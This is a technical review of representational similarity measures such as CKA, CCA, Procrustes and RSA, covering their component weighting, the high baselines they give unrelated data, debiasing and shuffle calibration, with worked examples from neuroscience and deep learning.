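An unpenalized regression has the same problem, because 1,000 adjustable weights can reproduce a neuron's responses to 50 images exactly, even if the network is random. Testing the fit on held-out images reveals the failure. Many different sets of weights fit the first 50 images perfectly, and the ridge penalty favours small weights. That preference depends on the scale of the units, so some linear mixing changes the score and the theorem doesn't apply. SVCCA has no held-out test, so it avoids the problem only if it drops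 enough components to leave far fewer directions than images.

More stimuli would help, but Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images, and they find it unnatural that a measure could need more examples than the network learned from. Raghu and colleagues partly avoid this problem when comparing the same layer in two networks, by treating each position in the image as a separate row and each channel (a filter applied at every position) as a column. A layer with 64 channels at 100 positions turns 50 images into a table of 5,000 rows and 64 columns. This method requires positions to correspond across the two systems, and in different layers they may not. When stimuli far outnumber units, the theorem does not apply, and the case against CCA depends on whether the sizes of components matter.

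### Three questions and two research traditions

Wu and colleagues distinguish three properties that two systems might share. Soft matching measures whether individual units have the same tuning. Procrustes, CKA and RSA compare the shape of the representation, meaning how the stimuli lie relative to one another. Linear predictivity and CCA measure whether weighted sums of units can extract the same information from both systems. Linear predictivity in only one direction shows that the predictor contains the target's information, but the predictor may also contain much else.

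Neuroscientists had good reasons to prefer regression. Kazemian observes that most brain areas, including IT, do not have exactly the same units in different individuals, so one-to-one matching would be too strict even between two animals. Regression instead combines many model units into a "synthetic neuron" for each recorded neuron. It also produces a model of each recording site that can predict responses to new images. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* fitted such a map from each network layer to single electrodes. Early layers predicted V4, an intermediate visual area, better than late layers did, while late layers predicted IT better. A CKA score could also rank the layers, but it could not predict the responses at any one electrode.

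Researchers comparing artificial networks can observe every unit, often have very wide layers, and rarely need to predict one particular unit. In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues knew of no study that had used linear regression to measure similarity between networks, although Klabunde and colleagues credit Li and colleagues with a sparse version in 2015. CKA is symmetric and needs neither fitting nor held-out data, and it did best in Kornblith and colleagues' own test on convolutional networks. They also objected in principle to regression penalties, because tuning one improves prediction on new data but makes it less clear what "similarity" means.

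The properties in the table below come mainly from Klabunde and colleagues and from Kornblith and colleagues. A shift adds a constant to all of one unit's responses.

| Measure | Mapping allowed | Changes the score ignores | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | Pairing of units, split where sizes differ | Reordering of units, uniform rescaling, shifts | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation or reflection | Rotation, uniform rescaling, shifts | Yes |
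| Linear predictivity (ridge) | Weighted sums of the predictor's units | Rotation and shifts of the predictor; uniform rescaling if the analyst retunes the penalty | No |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map on both sides | All invertible linear mixing, shifts | Yes |
| SVCCA | As CCA, after dropping small components | Rotation, uniform rescaling, shifts; other mixing only if the same directions survive the cut | Yes |
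| PWCCA | As CCA, with weights from one system | Uniform rescaling and shifts, but not rotation of the system that sets the weights | No |
| Linear CKA | None | Rotation, uniform rescaling, shifts | Yes |
| RSA | None | Rotation, uniform rescaling and shifts with Euclidean distance; not rotation with correlation distance | Yes |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (inner product) | None | Rotation, uniform rescaling | Yes |

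## Why do the measures give different scores to the same pair of systems?

Two measures can give different scores to the same pair of systems even when both are calculated correctly and the data contain no noise. Much of the difference arises because the measures weight the small components of a system's activity differently.

### One lost feature, eleven scores

Suppose system X has two units and responds to four pictures. Unit 1 separates dogs from trucks, and unit 2 separates pictures facing left from pictures facing right. System Y has a single unit, an exact copy of unit 1.

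| Picture | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog facing left | 1.58 | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| dog facing right | 1.58 | −0.5 | 1.58 |
| truck facing left | −1.58 | 0.5 | −1.58 |
| truck facing right | −1.58 | −0.5 | −1.58 |

The squared responses add up to 10 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2, and the two units are uncorrelated, so direction accounts for one eleventh of X's variance. It accounts for none of Y's, because in Y the two dogs produce the same response, and so do the two trucks. A decoder trained to distinguish left from right is therefore correct every time on X but performs at chance on Y.

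| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | 1 |
| Linear predictivity, from X to Y | 1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation over one dimension | 1 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distances, Pearson | 0.996 |
| Linear CKA | 0.995 |
| Procrustes, cosine form | 0.953 |
| Linear predictivity, from Y to X | 0.909 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distances, Spearman | 0.87 |
| Procrustes, angular form | 0.81 |
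| CCA, mean squared correlation over two dimensions | 0.5 |
| Soft matching correlation | 0.5 |

Unit 1 and its copy have an inner product of 10, and unit 2 and the copy have an inner product of 0. Linear CKA squares these inner products, so its numerator is 10², or 100, and its denominator is √(10² + 1²) × 10, or 100.5. The cosine form of Procrustes, also called normalized Bures similarity, does not square the shared component, so it equals 10 / √(11 × 10). The angular form converts that cosine into an angle and rescales it from 0 to 1.

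Regression from X to Y is perfect because Y is the first of X's two units. Regression from Y to X explains all of unit 1 and none of unit 2, which amounts to 10/11 of X's variance. CCA finds one pair of directions, with a correlation of 1. Kornblith and colleagues average over the dimensions of the smaller system, which gives a score of 1, but averaging over both of X's dimensions gives 0.5.

The two RSA scores differ because of ties. In X, the squared distance is 1 between pictures that differ only in direction, 10 between pictures that differ only in kind, and 11 between pictures that differ in both. In Y, these distances are 0, 10 and 10. The change from 11 to 10 barely affects Pearson correlation, but Spearman correlation depends only on rank order, so the new tie lowers it even though the original difference was small.

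One research group could thus report 0.995 for this pair and another 0.5. A reader could not tell from either number that Y contains no information about direction.

### How each measure weights the components

Kornblith and colleagues explain CKA's behaviour by breaking each Gram matrix into eigenvectors and eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a pattern across the stimuli, scaled to length 1, such as "positive for dogs and negative for trucks". Its eigenvalue is the total squared response that follows the pattern. These are the principal components again, described by where each stimulus falls along them. If X has patterns uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and Y has patterns vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ, then

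CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is the squared correlation between two patterns. CKA multiplies it by both eigenvalues, so a match between two large components counts far more than a match between two small ones. In the example, the dog–truck pattern contributes 10 × 10 to the numerator, while the direction pattern would contribute only 1 × 1 even if Y had kept it at full strength.

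The corresponding sum for CCA leaves out the eigenvalues of both systems, and the one for regression keeps only those of the system it predicts. Procrustes has no such simple formula in general, but when the two systems' components line up, it adds √(λᵢμᵢ) for each matching pair.

The measures also differ in how their scores change with the strength of the lost axis. Let r be the total squared response along the lost axis divided by the total squared response along the axis that Y keeps.

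| r | Linear CKA, 1/√(1 + r²) | Procrustes cosine, 1/√(1 + r) | Regression from Y to X, 1/(1 + r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.953 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

Suppose two systems share a main axis, but only one has a second feature, with r times that axis's strength. When r is small, the missing feature lowers the regression score by about r, the Procrustes cosine by about r/2 and CKA by about r²/2. A feature with a hundredth of the main axis's strength lowers CKA by only 0.00005. *Geometric Stability* (2026) found the same pattern in larger, synthetic representations. CKA stayed above 0.999 when a small amount of noise was added only outside the components that explained 90 per cent of the variance, but it changed substantially when the largest component was deleted.

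CKA stays high when one system lacks a small component, but it falls sharply when a component is large in one system and small in the other. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagined two systems that contain signals A and B in opposite 99-to-1 proportions. Regression and CCA both score the two as identical. *Contravariance Theory* derives the linear CKA of such a pair as 2M/(M² + 1), where M is the number of copies of the favoured signal for each copy of the other. With M at 99, CKA is 0.02, and the Procrustes cosine is 0.20. The two systems can still compute exactly the same function if the next layer gives each copy a proportionally smaller weight.

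Recording methods can change these weights without any change in the brain. Electrodes usually sample a few small patches of cortex, and neighbouring neurons often respond alike. *Contravariance Theory* considers a brain area made of K equally strong patches with unrelated similarity tables. An array confined to one patch would score only 1/√K on RSA against the whole area, or 0.5 with four patches, even though a regression from the whole area would predict the array's responses perfectly.

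Whether favouring large components is a fault depends on where the important information is. Kornblith and colleagues defend it by arguing that separately trained networks share their large components. They trained two networks to sort small images into ten classes, and the last layers before the output shared only about ten dimensions, which matches the number of classes. This supports favouring large components in networks trained to classify. But in a brain area that serves many purposes, a variable that matters to the animal may account for little of the variance.

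### Optimizing random data for a high score

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos et al., 2024) tests how much a high score guarantees. Cloos and colleagues started with a table of random numbers the same shape as a table of neural recordings. Because the measures are differentiable, the team could calculate how a small change to each number would affect the score. They repeatedly adjusted the whole table to raise its score against the recordings, and stopped when the score came close to 1.

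They did this with recordings from five monkey experiments. Two came from the prefrontal cortex and the frontal eye field, while monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of a field of dots, depending on a cue. The others came from the motor cortex while monkeys reached, from IT while they viewed objects, and from the early visual areas V1 and V2 while they viewed textures. As each score rose, the team checked how accurately a linear decoder could read a task variable from the artificial data. In the dot experiments, this variable was the context, meaning whether the monkey was supposed to attend to colour or motion.

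In the frontal eye field data, artificial tables reached CKA scores near 1 even though the context was harder to decode from them than from the real neurons. The same happened with unpenalized regression scored on the data used to fit it. Overfitting probably explains part of the regression result, since the regression used 278 columns to fit 462 rows. But it cannot explain all of it, because ridge regression tested on held-out conditions also gave high scores, at some penalty settings, to tables that lacked task information.

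The order in which the artificial data captured the principal components explains the result for CKA. Under every measure, the largest component of the recordings appeared first. Data optimized for angular Procrustes then captured smaller components at moderate scores, whereas data optimized for CKA captured them only when the score was already very high. Decoding the context from the real neurons required at least several components, so the artificial data could score high on CKA before containing enough of them. Cloos and colleagues then replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variance along each component, and the components appeared at nearly the same scores as before. The order therefore followed the distribution of variance and depended little on what the neurons encoded.

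They also derived the sensitivity of the scores directly. If noise of equal variance replaces component k of a dataset, the scores between the original and the damaged copy are approximately

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Procrustes cosine ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ

Both formulas matched the scores calculated on the five datasets. The angular form of Procrustes is even more sensitive to small components, because the angle between two nearly identical systems grows quickly as their cosine falls below 1. Losing a component that carries 1 per cent of the variance lowers the cosine by 0.01 and the angular score by 0.09.

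These results make it hard to say what counts as a good score. Cloos and colleagues defined one as the score at which decoding accuracy from the artificial data had risen 90 per cent of the way from chance to the accuracy from the real neurons. For the prefrontal recordings, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. Even on a single measure, angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 for the prefrontal recordings but more than 0.8 for the frontal eye field recordings, although the two tasks were similar. A threshold published for one experiment therefore cannot be applied to another.

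In the decoding test, some artificial tables encoded the task variable better than the neural recordings they were optimized to resemble. The team suspected that optimization had removed noise, but dropping the small components from the recordings did not produce the same improvement, and they did not explain the effect.

Optimizing random data for a high CKA score proves that data can score highly while lacking task information, but it does not show that trained networks with high scores usually lack such information. A network that has learned the colour-and-motion task must represent the context somehow to perform it. The path the data takes during optimization also depends on both the measure and the optimization method, a limitation that Cloos and colleagues acknowledge.

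Their comparison of trained models does not have this weakness. They trained recurrent neural networks, which carry activity forward from one moment to the next, on simplified versions of the two dot tasks, using three architectures and three kinds of nonlinearity. The measures disagreed about which networks most resembled the recordings and about whether the networks passed two baselines. The first baseline compared two separate groups of the recorded neurons with each other. The second compared the recordings with a version in which every condition had the same average time course, which removes all information about the task. If a network fails to beat the second baseline, its score is no reason to think that it represents the task as the monkey does.

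### Which scores constrain each other

The measures can disagree only to a certain extent, because some combinations of scores are impossible. Cloos and colleagues tested which combinations are possible by optimizing a table towards two target scores at once, such as 0.9 on one measure and 0.3 on another, and recording how close it came. With the frontal eye field recordings as the reference, a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could come with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

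Procrustes scores constrained unpenalized regression scores in the same way. A table with an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 always scored above 0.9 on regression, but a table with a regression score of 0.9 could have many different Procrustes scores. This is because regression permits a wider family of mappings, which includes every rotation with rescaling. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that widening the family of permitted mappings can never lower the share of variance explained. They checked this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image networks. In every pair, the unrestricted linear fit scored highest, followed by rotation with rescaling, then rotation alone.

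The guarantee covers only the best possible fit, measured on the data used for fitting, so it does not hold when the fit is penalized or tested on held-out conditions. In experiments by Cloos and colleagues, the score from ridge regression tested on held-out conditions could take almost any value for a given Procrustes score. CKA and the common form of RSA that compares uncentered Euclidean distances by cosine were also mostly independent of each other. Centering the distances made these two scores move together, as they must mathematically.

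Ordinary trained networks cover only part of the range of scores that optimized data can reach. Among fully connected networks, Almudévar and Ortega found that the fit from rotation and rescaling accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in CKA scores and 91 per cent in RSA scores, but only 65 per cent in SVCCA scores, which they attribute to SVCCA discarding small components. So CKA, RSA and Procrustes may broadly agree about which layers of similar networks are close and which are far apart, but it is much harder to rank several networks that all resemble a brain to about the same degree.

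### Scores as agreement between decoders

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that several similarity scores are averages over decoders. The experiments on artificial data compare similarity scores with decoding as though the two were separate.

Their derivation begins with a decoding target z, a list with one number for each of the M stimuli, such as +1 for left and −1 for right. A linear decoder multiplies the centered responses X by a list of weights w to give a readout, Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximize

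(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term rewards a readout that lines up with the target. The second is a cost, and the matrix G determines what the decoder pays for. Setting the slope to zero gives the best weights, w\* = (1/M) G⁻¹Xᵀz. The readout is then Kₓz, where

Kₓ = (1/M) XG⁻¹Xᵀ

The same steps for the other system give a readout K_Y z. The inner product of the two readouts, zᵀKₓK_Y z, measures how much the decoders agree about this target. To cover more than one task, Harvey and colleagues average over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across stimuli. The average agreement is the sum of the products of matching entries in Kₓ and K_Y. Dividing it by the Frobenius norm of each matrix puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

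If the penalty on the decoder is only for large weights, G is a multiple of the identity matrix and Kₓ is the Gram matrix XXᵀ up to scale. The average agreement is then exactly linear CKA. If the penalty is for the activity of the decoder's readout instead, G is the covariance matrix of the responses, and the average agreement between two systems with equal numbers of units is the mean squared canonical correlation. Combining the two penalties gives intermediate measures, including GULP, which corresponds to ridge regression.

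The derivation shows how CKA can be 0.995 for the pictures of dogs and trucks when one decoder fails completely. A random target contains, on average, equal amounts of the dog–truck pattern and the direction pattern. Because large weights are penalized, the decoder for X reads out the dog–truck pattern ten times more strongly than the direction pattern. Agreement about kind therefore outweighs the complete lack of agreement about direction. When the penalty is on activity instead, X's decoder reads out both patterns equally strongly, and the normalized agreement drops to 0.71. This is a third value for CCA, besides 0.5 and 1, because the normalization divides by √2 when one system has two dimensions and the other has one.

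The scores also depend on the choice of targets. Random labels give equal weight to every way of dividing up the stimuli, although few of those divisions are useful to an animal or a network. Harvey and colleagues give a version of the formula for other distributions of targets, but a modest change in the weighting may have little effect on the score. To bring the CKA-type score for the example down to 0.71, the direction pattern would need 100 times the variance of the dog–truck pattern in the targets.

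They also suggest reporting the agreement for the best or the worst target, both of which are easy to compute. The worst-case agreement is 0 in the example, a problem that the average hid. But the worst case is of limited use, because whenever there are more stimuli than units, some target is invisible to the decoder and the worst-case agreement can never rise above 0. A fixed set of targets chosen for the question being studied would be more informative, and Harvey and colleagues mention this as possible future work.

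Procrustes distance is not an average of this kind, but it does limit how far the decoders can differ. Let D² be the average squared difference between the two readouts, and let P be the Procrustes distance after the same normalization, with the diagonal of each K matrix summing to 1. Then

P⁴ / R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R

R, the participation ratio of Kₓ − K_Y, estimates how many dimensions the difference between the systems is spread over, and is at least 2 under this normalization. The right-hand side shows that a small Procrustes distance forces the decoders to agree on average. The left-hand side gives a much weaker guarantee in the other direction. If D is 0.1 and R is 2, the Procrustes distance cannot exceed 0.38, but if R is 50 it can reach 0.84, out of a maximum of 1.41. Many small differences in separate dimensions can add up to a large Procrustes distance while barely affecting the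 average decoder. This explains the one-way relation between Procrustes and CKA that Cloos and colleagues had found by optimization.

*Contravariance Theory* proves that as linear CKA approaches 1, the mismatch that remains after the best rotation and rescaling must approach zero. The guarantee is weak at the scores researchers usually report. For example, if the rescaled Gram matrices differ along 100 dimensions and the larger system has a participation ratio of 10, a CKA of 0.99 still allows up to 45 per cent of that system's squared responses to go unmatched. The limit falls to 4.5 per cent only when CKA reaches 0.9999.

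Agreement between decoders shows that a later stage could read similar information out of each system, but not that any later stage does. Experiments are needed to test whether the score tracks the behaviour of real models. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that these measures were never intended to establish that two systems share a mechanism. Two populations of neurons can support the same linear readouts even if their individual cells play different roles.

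## Can two unrelated systems get a high score?

Two unrelated systems can score above 0.9 on linear CKA. A measure's null baseline is the average score it gives to two unrelated representations. For CKA and several other measures, this baseline is close to zero only when the stimuli far outnumber the units. Brain studies often have more units than stimuli, because scanner time is expensive and one scan yields hundreds or thousands of voxels.

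### Why unrelated data score above zero

Suppose X and Y are two tables of independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each has n rows for the stimuli and d columns for the units. Linear CKA compares their Gram matrices, which have two kinds of entry:

- A diagonal entry is a stimulus's inner product with itself. It adds up d squares, so it is always positive and close to d.
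- An off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two different stimuli. It adds up d products that are as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages 0, and its square averages d.

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the products of matching entries. The n diagonal entries contribute about d² each, or nd² in total, while the off-diagonal products cancel out on average because X and Y are unrelated. The two matrices are about the same size, so the denominator is roughly the sum of the squared entries of either one. This is nd² from the diagonal and about n²d from the rest. Therefore

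CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 100 images and 1,000 units in each system, the baseline CKA score for unrelated systems is 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. This score comes entirely from the diagonal of the similarity matrices, because every image resembles itself in both systems and CKA counts this as agreement.

Mutual nearest neighbours avoids the problem because an image cannot be its own neighbour. If two systems are unrelated, each image has two random lists of k neighbours, one from each system, drawn from the other n − 1 images. An image on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being on the other, so the baseline score is k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of units.

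| Images | Linear CKA, 1,000 independent units | Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić tested other measures on simulated unrelated data. Procrustes similarity rose with the number of units, as CKA did. The average canonical correlation peaked when there were about as many units as stimuli, and PWCCA rose towards its maximum. SVCCA barely changed, because it first reduces each system to a fixed number of components. RSA with Spearman correlation stayed near zero. Like mutual nearest neighbours, it leaves out each stimulus's comparison with itself.

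Real units are correlated, which lowers the baseline. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that CKA's baseline grows with each layer's participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions its activity occupies. For Gaussian data, this ratio replaces d in the formula. A layer of 1,000 units that varies equally along only ten directions therefore has a baseline of 10/110, or 0.09, with 100 images.

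A high baseline also hides real differences. Suppose half of each unit's variance comes from a signal it shares with one unit in the other system. Linear CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited images, but with 100 images and 1,000 units it is about 0.93, barely above the 0.91 for unrelated systems. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of stimuli is fixed, adding more such units pushes CKA towards 1 whatever its true value.

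### Removing the diagonal

Debiased CKA leaves out each stimulus's comparison with itself. The analyst computes a Gram matrix for each system and sets its diagonal to zero. The other entries then need centering, with divisors that allow for the missing diagonal:

ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − (sum of row i)/(n − 2) − (sum of column j)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2))

The diagonal stays at zero. The score is the cosine between the two corrected matrices, as in standard CKA. Scores for unrelated data now average about zero, so individual scores can be slightly negative.

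Linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, so statisticians knew of the problem long before CKA became popular. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) describes a modified coefficient from Smilde and colleagues that deletes the diagonal. In a simulation with 20 observations and 100 variables in each dataset, the modified coefficient stayed around zero, while the formula above gives 0.83 for the standard version. Later work found that the modified coefficient was still somewhat biased. Kornblith and colleagues added the debiased version of CKA to an updated edition of their 2019 paper, but researchers continued to publish standard scores.

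Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much the correction matters for real recordings. They used brain responses to photographs of objects from three people in an fMRI scanner and three in an MEG scanner, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. They compared these with the layers of two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, under three conditions:

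- the real responses, correctly paired with the images
- the same responses with their rows shuffled, so that the brain's response to a chair might be paired with the network's response to a dog
- random numbers in a table of the same shape

Standard CKA gave high scores to the random numbers. It scored the shuffled fMRI data almost as high as the correctly paired fMRI data, and it scored shuffled and correctly paired MEG data equally. Debiased CKA was zero for both the random numbers and the shuffled data. It was slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI data but showed no similarity for the MEG data. Murphy and colleagues think better preprocessing might change the MEG result. Only the debiased scores reproduced the familiar pattern of early visual areas matching early network layers and higher areas matching later ones.

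The size of a brain region can also create a false ranking. In the fMRI data, the primary visual area V1 averaged 997 voxels and the left fusiform face area averaged 112, with 720 images for both. When two systems have different widths, the baseline for independent units is

1 / √((1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂))

The factor depends on the table's width, so a table of random numbers the same size as the V1 table would score about twice as high as one the same size as the face-area table, whichever layer they were compared with. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for evidence that the layer resembles V1.

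For a fixed pair of tables, the average CKA over all shuffles depends only on their participation ratios and the number of stimuli. Real voxels are correlated, so they occupy fewer dimensions than random numbers and have a lower baseline. The shuffled scores therefore do not require the brain and the network to share any structure. This would also explain why giving the random numbers each voxel's mean and standard deviation made no difference, since the numbers were still uncorrelated. It is a simpler explanation than the one Murphy and colleagues suggest, which is that standard CKA responds partly to a general structure in brain data, such as the typical fMRI response to looking at a picture.

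### Recording only a few neurons

Using few stimuli raises CKA, but recording few neurons lowers it. Debiasing corrects only the effect of few stimuli. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, criticise Murphy and colleagues for treating debiased CKA as a cure for sensitivity to the number of units as well. It gives zero for unrelated data however many units there are, but this does not hold when the systems really are similar. If neurons have equal variance, the debiased score is on average about

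true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

where Q is the number of recorded neurons and γ is the participation ratio of the whole population. Suppose two recordings sample the same brain area, whose activity has a participation ratio of 100. The true CKA is 1. But with 100 neurons in each recording, the debiased score averages about 0.50, and with 20 neurons it averages about 0.17.

The error comes from the denominator, which compares each recording with itself and so multiplies each neuron's responses by themselves, while the numerator compares different neurons. Chun and colleagues leave out the products of a neuron with itself, much as debiasing leaves out the products of a stimulus with itself. The ratio is still somewhat biased, but the remaining error was much smaller in their tests.

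They checked the method on recordings from about 1,000 electrodes in each of two monkeys. When they compared separate sets of electrodes from the same brain area of the same animal, standard and debiased CKA were both well below 1 and depended heavily on the number of electrodes. The corrected score was close to 1 even with very few electrodes. Between the two animals, the corrected score was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

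A low score for IT should be judged against how well the two monkeys matched each other. Image networks matched IT less well than V1, but the monkeys also matched each other less well in IT than in V1. Chun and colleagues found that, relative to this agreement between animals, the networks did about equally well in all three areas.

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, by Kang, Canatar and Chung, estimates how similar a model would be to the full brain population from recordings of only a few neurons. With few neurons, the measured principal components differ from those of the whole population, especially the small components. The method first assumes that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law and estimates how steeply they fall. It then uses random matrix theory to calculate how much each measured component should differ from the population's.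 Finally, it finds the overlaps between the full population and the model that best reproduce the measured overlaps. In simulations of two identical systems, the method recovered a similarity close to 1 from about 20 neurons. It also raised models' scores against 20 neurons from the visual area V2, but the true scores there are unknown.

Whether these errors change a ranking depends on the measure. In the formula from Chun and colleagues, the factor for a brain recording is the same for every model, so on average it lowers all their CKA scores by the same proportion and preserves their order. SVCCA does not reliably preserve the order. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain and two models with 200 stimuli. One model overlapped mainly with the brain's three largest components, and the other with the next three. The model that matched the smaller components had the higher true score, but it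 scored lower than the other model when they sampled only 30 neurons.

Both corrections assume that the recorded neurons are a random sample of the population, which electrode arrays rarely provide. If the unrecorded neurons differ systematically from those under the array, no formula can recover their activity. Splitting an array's electrodes into two sets does not test for this difference, because both sets record from the same patches of tissue.

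### Taking the best of many layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models should correspond, so they often score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. Even if the models are unrelated, more pairs mean more chances of a high score. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 would average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 would average 3.2.

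Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so searching across layer pairs raises the highest score by less than it would if the layers were independent, but the search still favours deeper models. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with between 2 and 128 layers and found that the highest CKA score rose with depth. Deeper models also tend to be wider, which can raise each pair's baseline score before the search begins.

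### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure with a known maximum. For a single pair of representations, it has four steps:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired data.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores.
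4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, all divided by 201, so the smallest possible value is about 0.005.

In the earlier example, 100 images and 1,000 units turned a true CKA of 0.25 into 0.93. If the threshold were exactly the average baseline of 0.91, the rescaling would return 0.25 (before rounding). The actual threshold is slightly higher, so the calibrated score is slightly lower than 0.25. Gröger and colleagues likewise found in simulations that calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely. Shuffling has the advantage of also working for measures such as Procrustes, which have no debiasing formula of this kind.

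When an analyst reports the highest score among many pairs of layers, each shuffle has to repeat the search for that score. The analyst first scores every pair and records the maximum. For each shuffle, the analyst applies one new order of the stimuli to all the layers of one model, rescores every pair and records the new maximum. These shuffled maxima determine the threshold. Using the same order for every layer preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because the maximum still favours pairs that scored high by chance.

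The repeated scoring is fairly quick because the Gram matrix is computed only once, and each shuffle just relabels its rows and columns. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for mutual nearest neighbours.

*From Plato to Aristotle* points out that calibrating the maximum can introduce its own error. The pair of layers with the highest baseline tends to set the threshold, even if a different pair has the highest score. Suppose two small models have a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.38. Two large models have a best score of 0.60, but another pair of layers has such a high baseline that the threshold is 0.50, so their calibrated score is only 0.20. If the large models' best-scoring pair has a low baseline, calibration has wrongly ranked the large models below the small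 ones. Debiased CKA avoids this because its baseline is zero for every pair, so it is sensible to debias each score before calibrating the maximum.

The choice of measure affects the debate over whether AI models are converging. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration largely removed the convergence trend in CKA but not in mutual nearest neighbours. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) used debiased CKA as their main measure to compare language models with vision models. They found that averaging a language model's activity over the words it generated improved the match with images. The improvement disappeared when they shuffled the captions and images, so averaging alone could not explain it.

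### What a corrected score still leaves out

Scoring higher than shuffled data is easy. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models, and every pair did so at the 5 per cent significance level. Such a result shows that two systems are related in some way, but the relationship could be as simple as both responding to an image's background. Shuffling also assumes that the stimuli are interchangeable. If a dataset contains ten photographs of each object, the analyst needs restricted shuffles that preserve this grouping, or the p-values may be misleading.

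These corrections do not change how CKA weights the components of a representation. In the earlier example of dogs and trucks facing left or right, linear CKA was 0.995 even though one system had no information about direction. With thousands of such pictures and every unit recorded, chance agreement would be negligible, and standard, debiased and calibrated CKA would all be about 0.995.

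## Does a similarity score track what a network computes?

Researchers often treat a high similarity score as a sign that two systems do the same job. To test this, they need a separate record of what each network does, such as its accuracy, its answer to each input, or the accuracy of a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activity of one layer. In studies that make this comparison, similarity scores do not always match behaviour, even in ordinary trained networks, and some measures follow behaviour more closely than others.

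### Moving the score without changing the answers

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) looked for changes to a layer that alter linear CKA without changing the network's answers. The simplest is to copy the layer's responses and shift the responses to some of the stimuli by the same distance in the same direction. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to that direction, the shift affects nothing downstream.

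The shift adds a new pattern to the copy, "moved or not moved". The variance of this pattern grows with the square of the distance, so a large enough shift makes it the copy's largest component by far. CKA weights components by their size, so it ends up measuring only how strongly the original layer already followed the same pattern. As the distance grows, the score approaches

CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖m‖² / V) × √R

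Here ρ is the share of stimuli left in place, m is their average response after centering, V is the average squared size of a response across all stimuli, and R is the layer's participation ratio. Suppose half the stimuli move, the gap between the two halves originally accounted for 10 per cent of the variance, and R is 9. CKA then falls towards 0.1 × √9 = 0.3. If only one typical stimulus out of 10,000 moves and R is 100, it falls towards about 0.001.

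Davari and colleagues first tested CKA on artificial data, with two neighbouring clusters of 10,000 points each. Moving one cluster as a block preserved every distance within both clusters, but linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2. CKA with an RBF kernel also fell, unless the kernel was very narrow. They then used the last hidden layer of a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Moving one class away from the boundaries between classes brought CKA close to 0, even though a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90 per cent accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but only when the image was moved a long distance.

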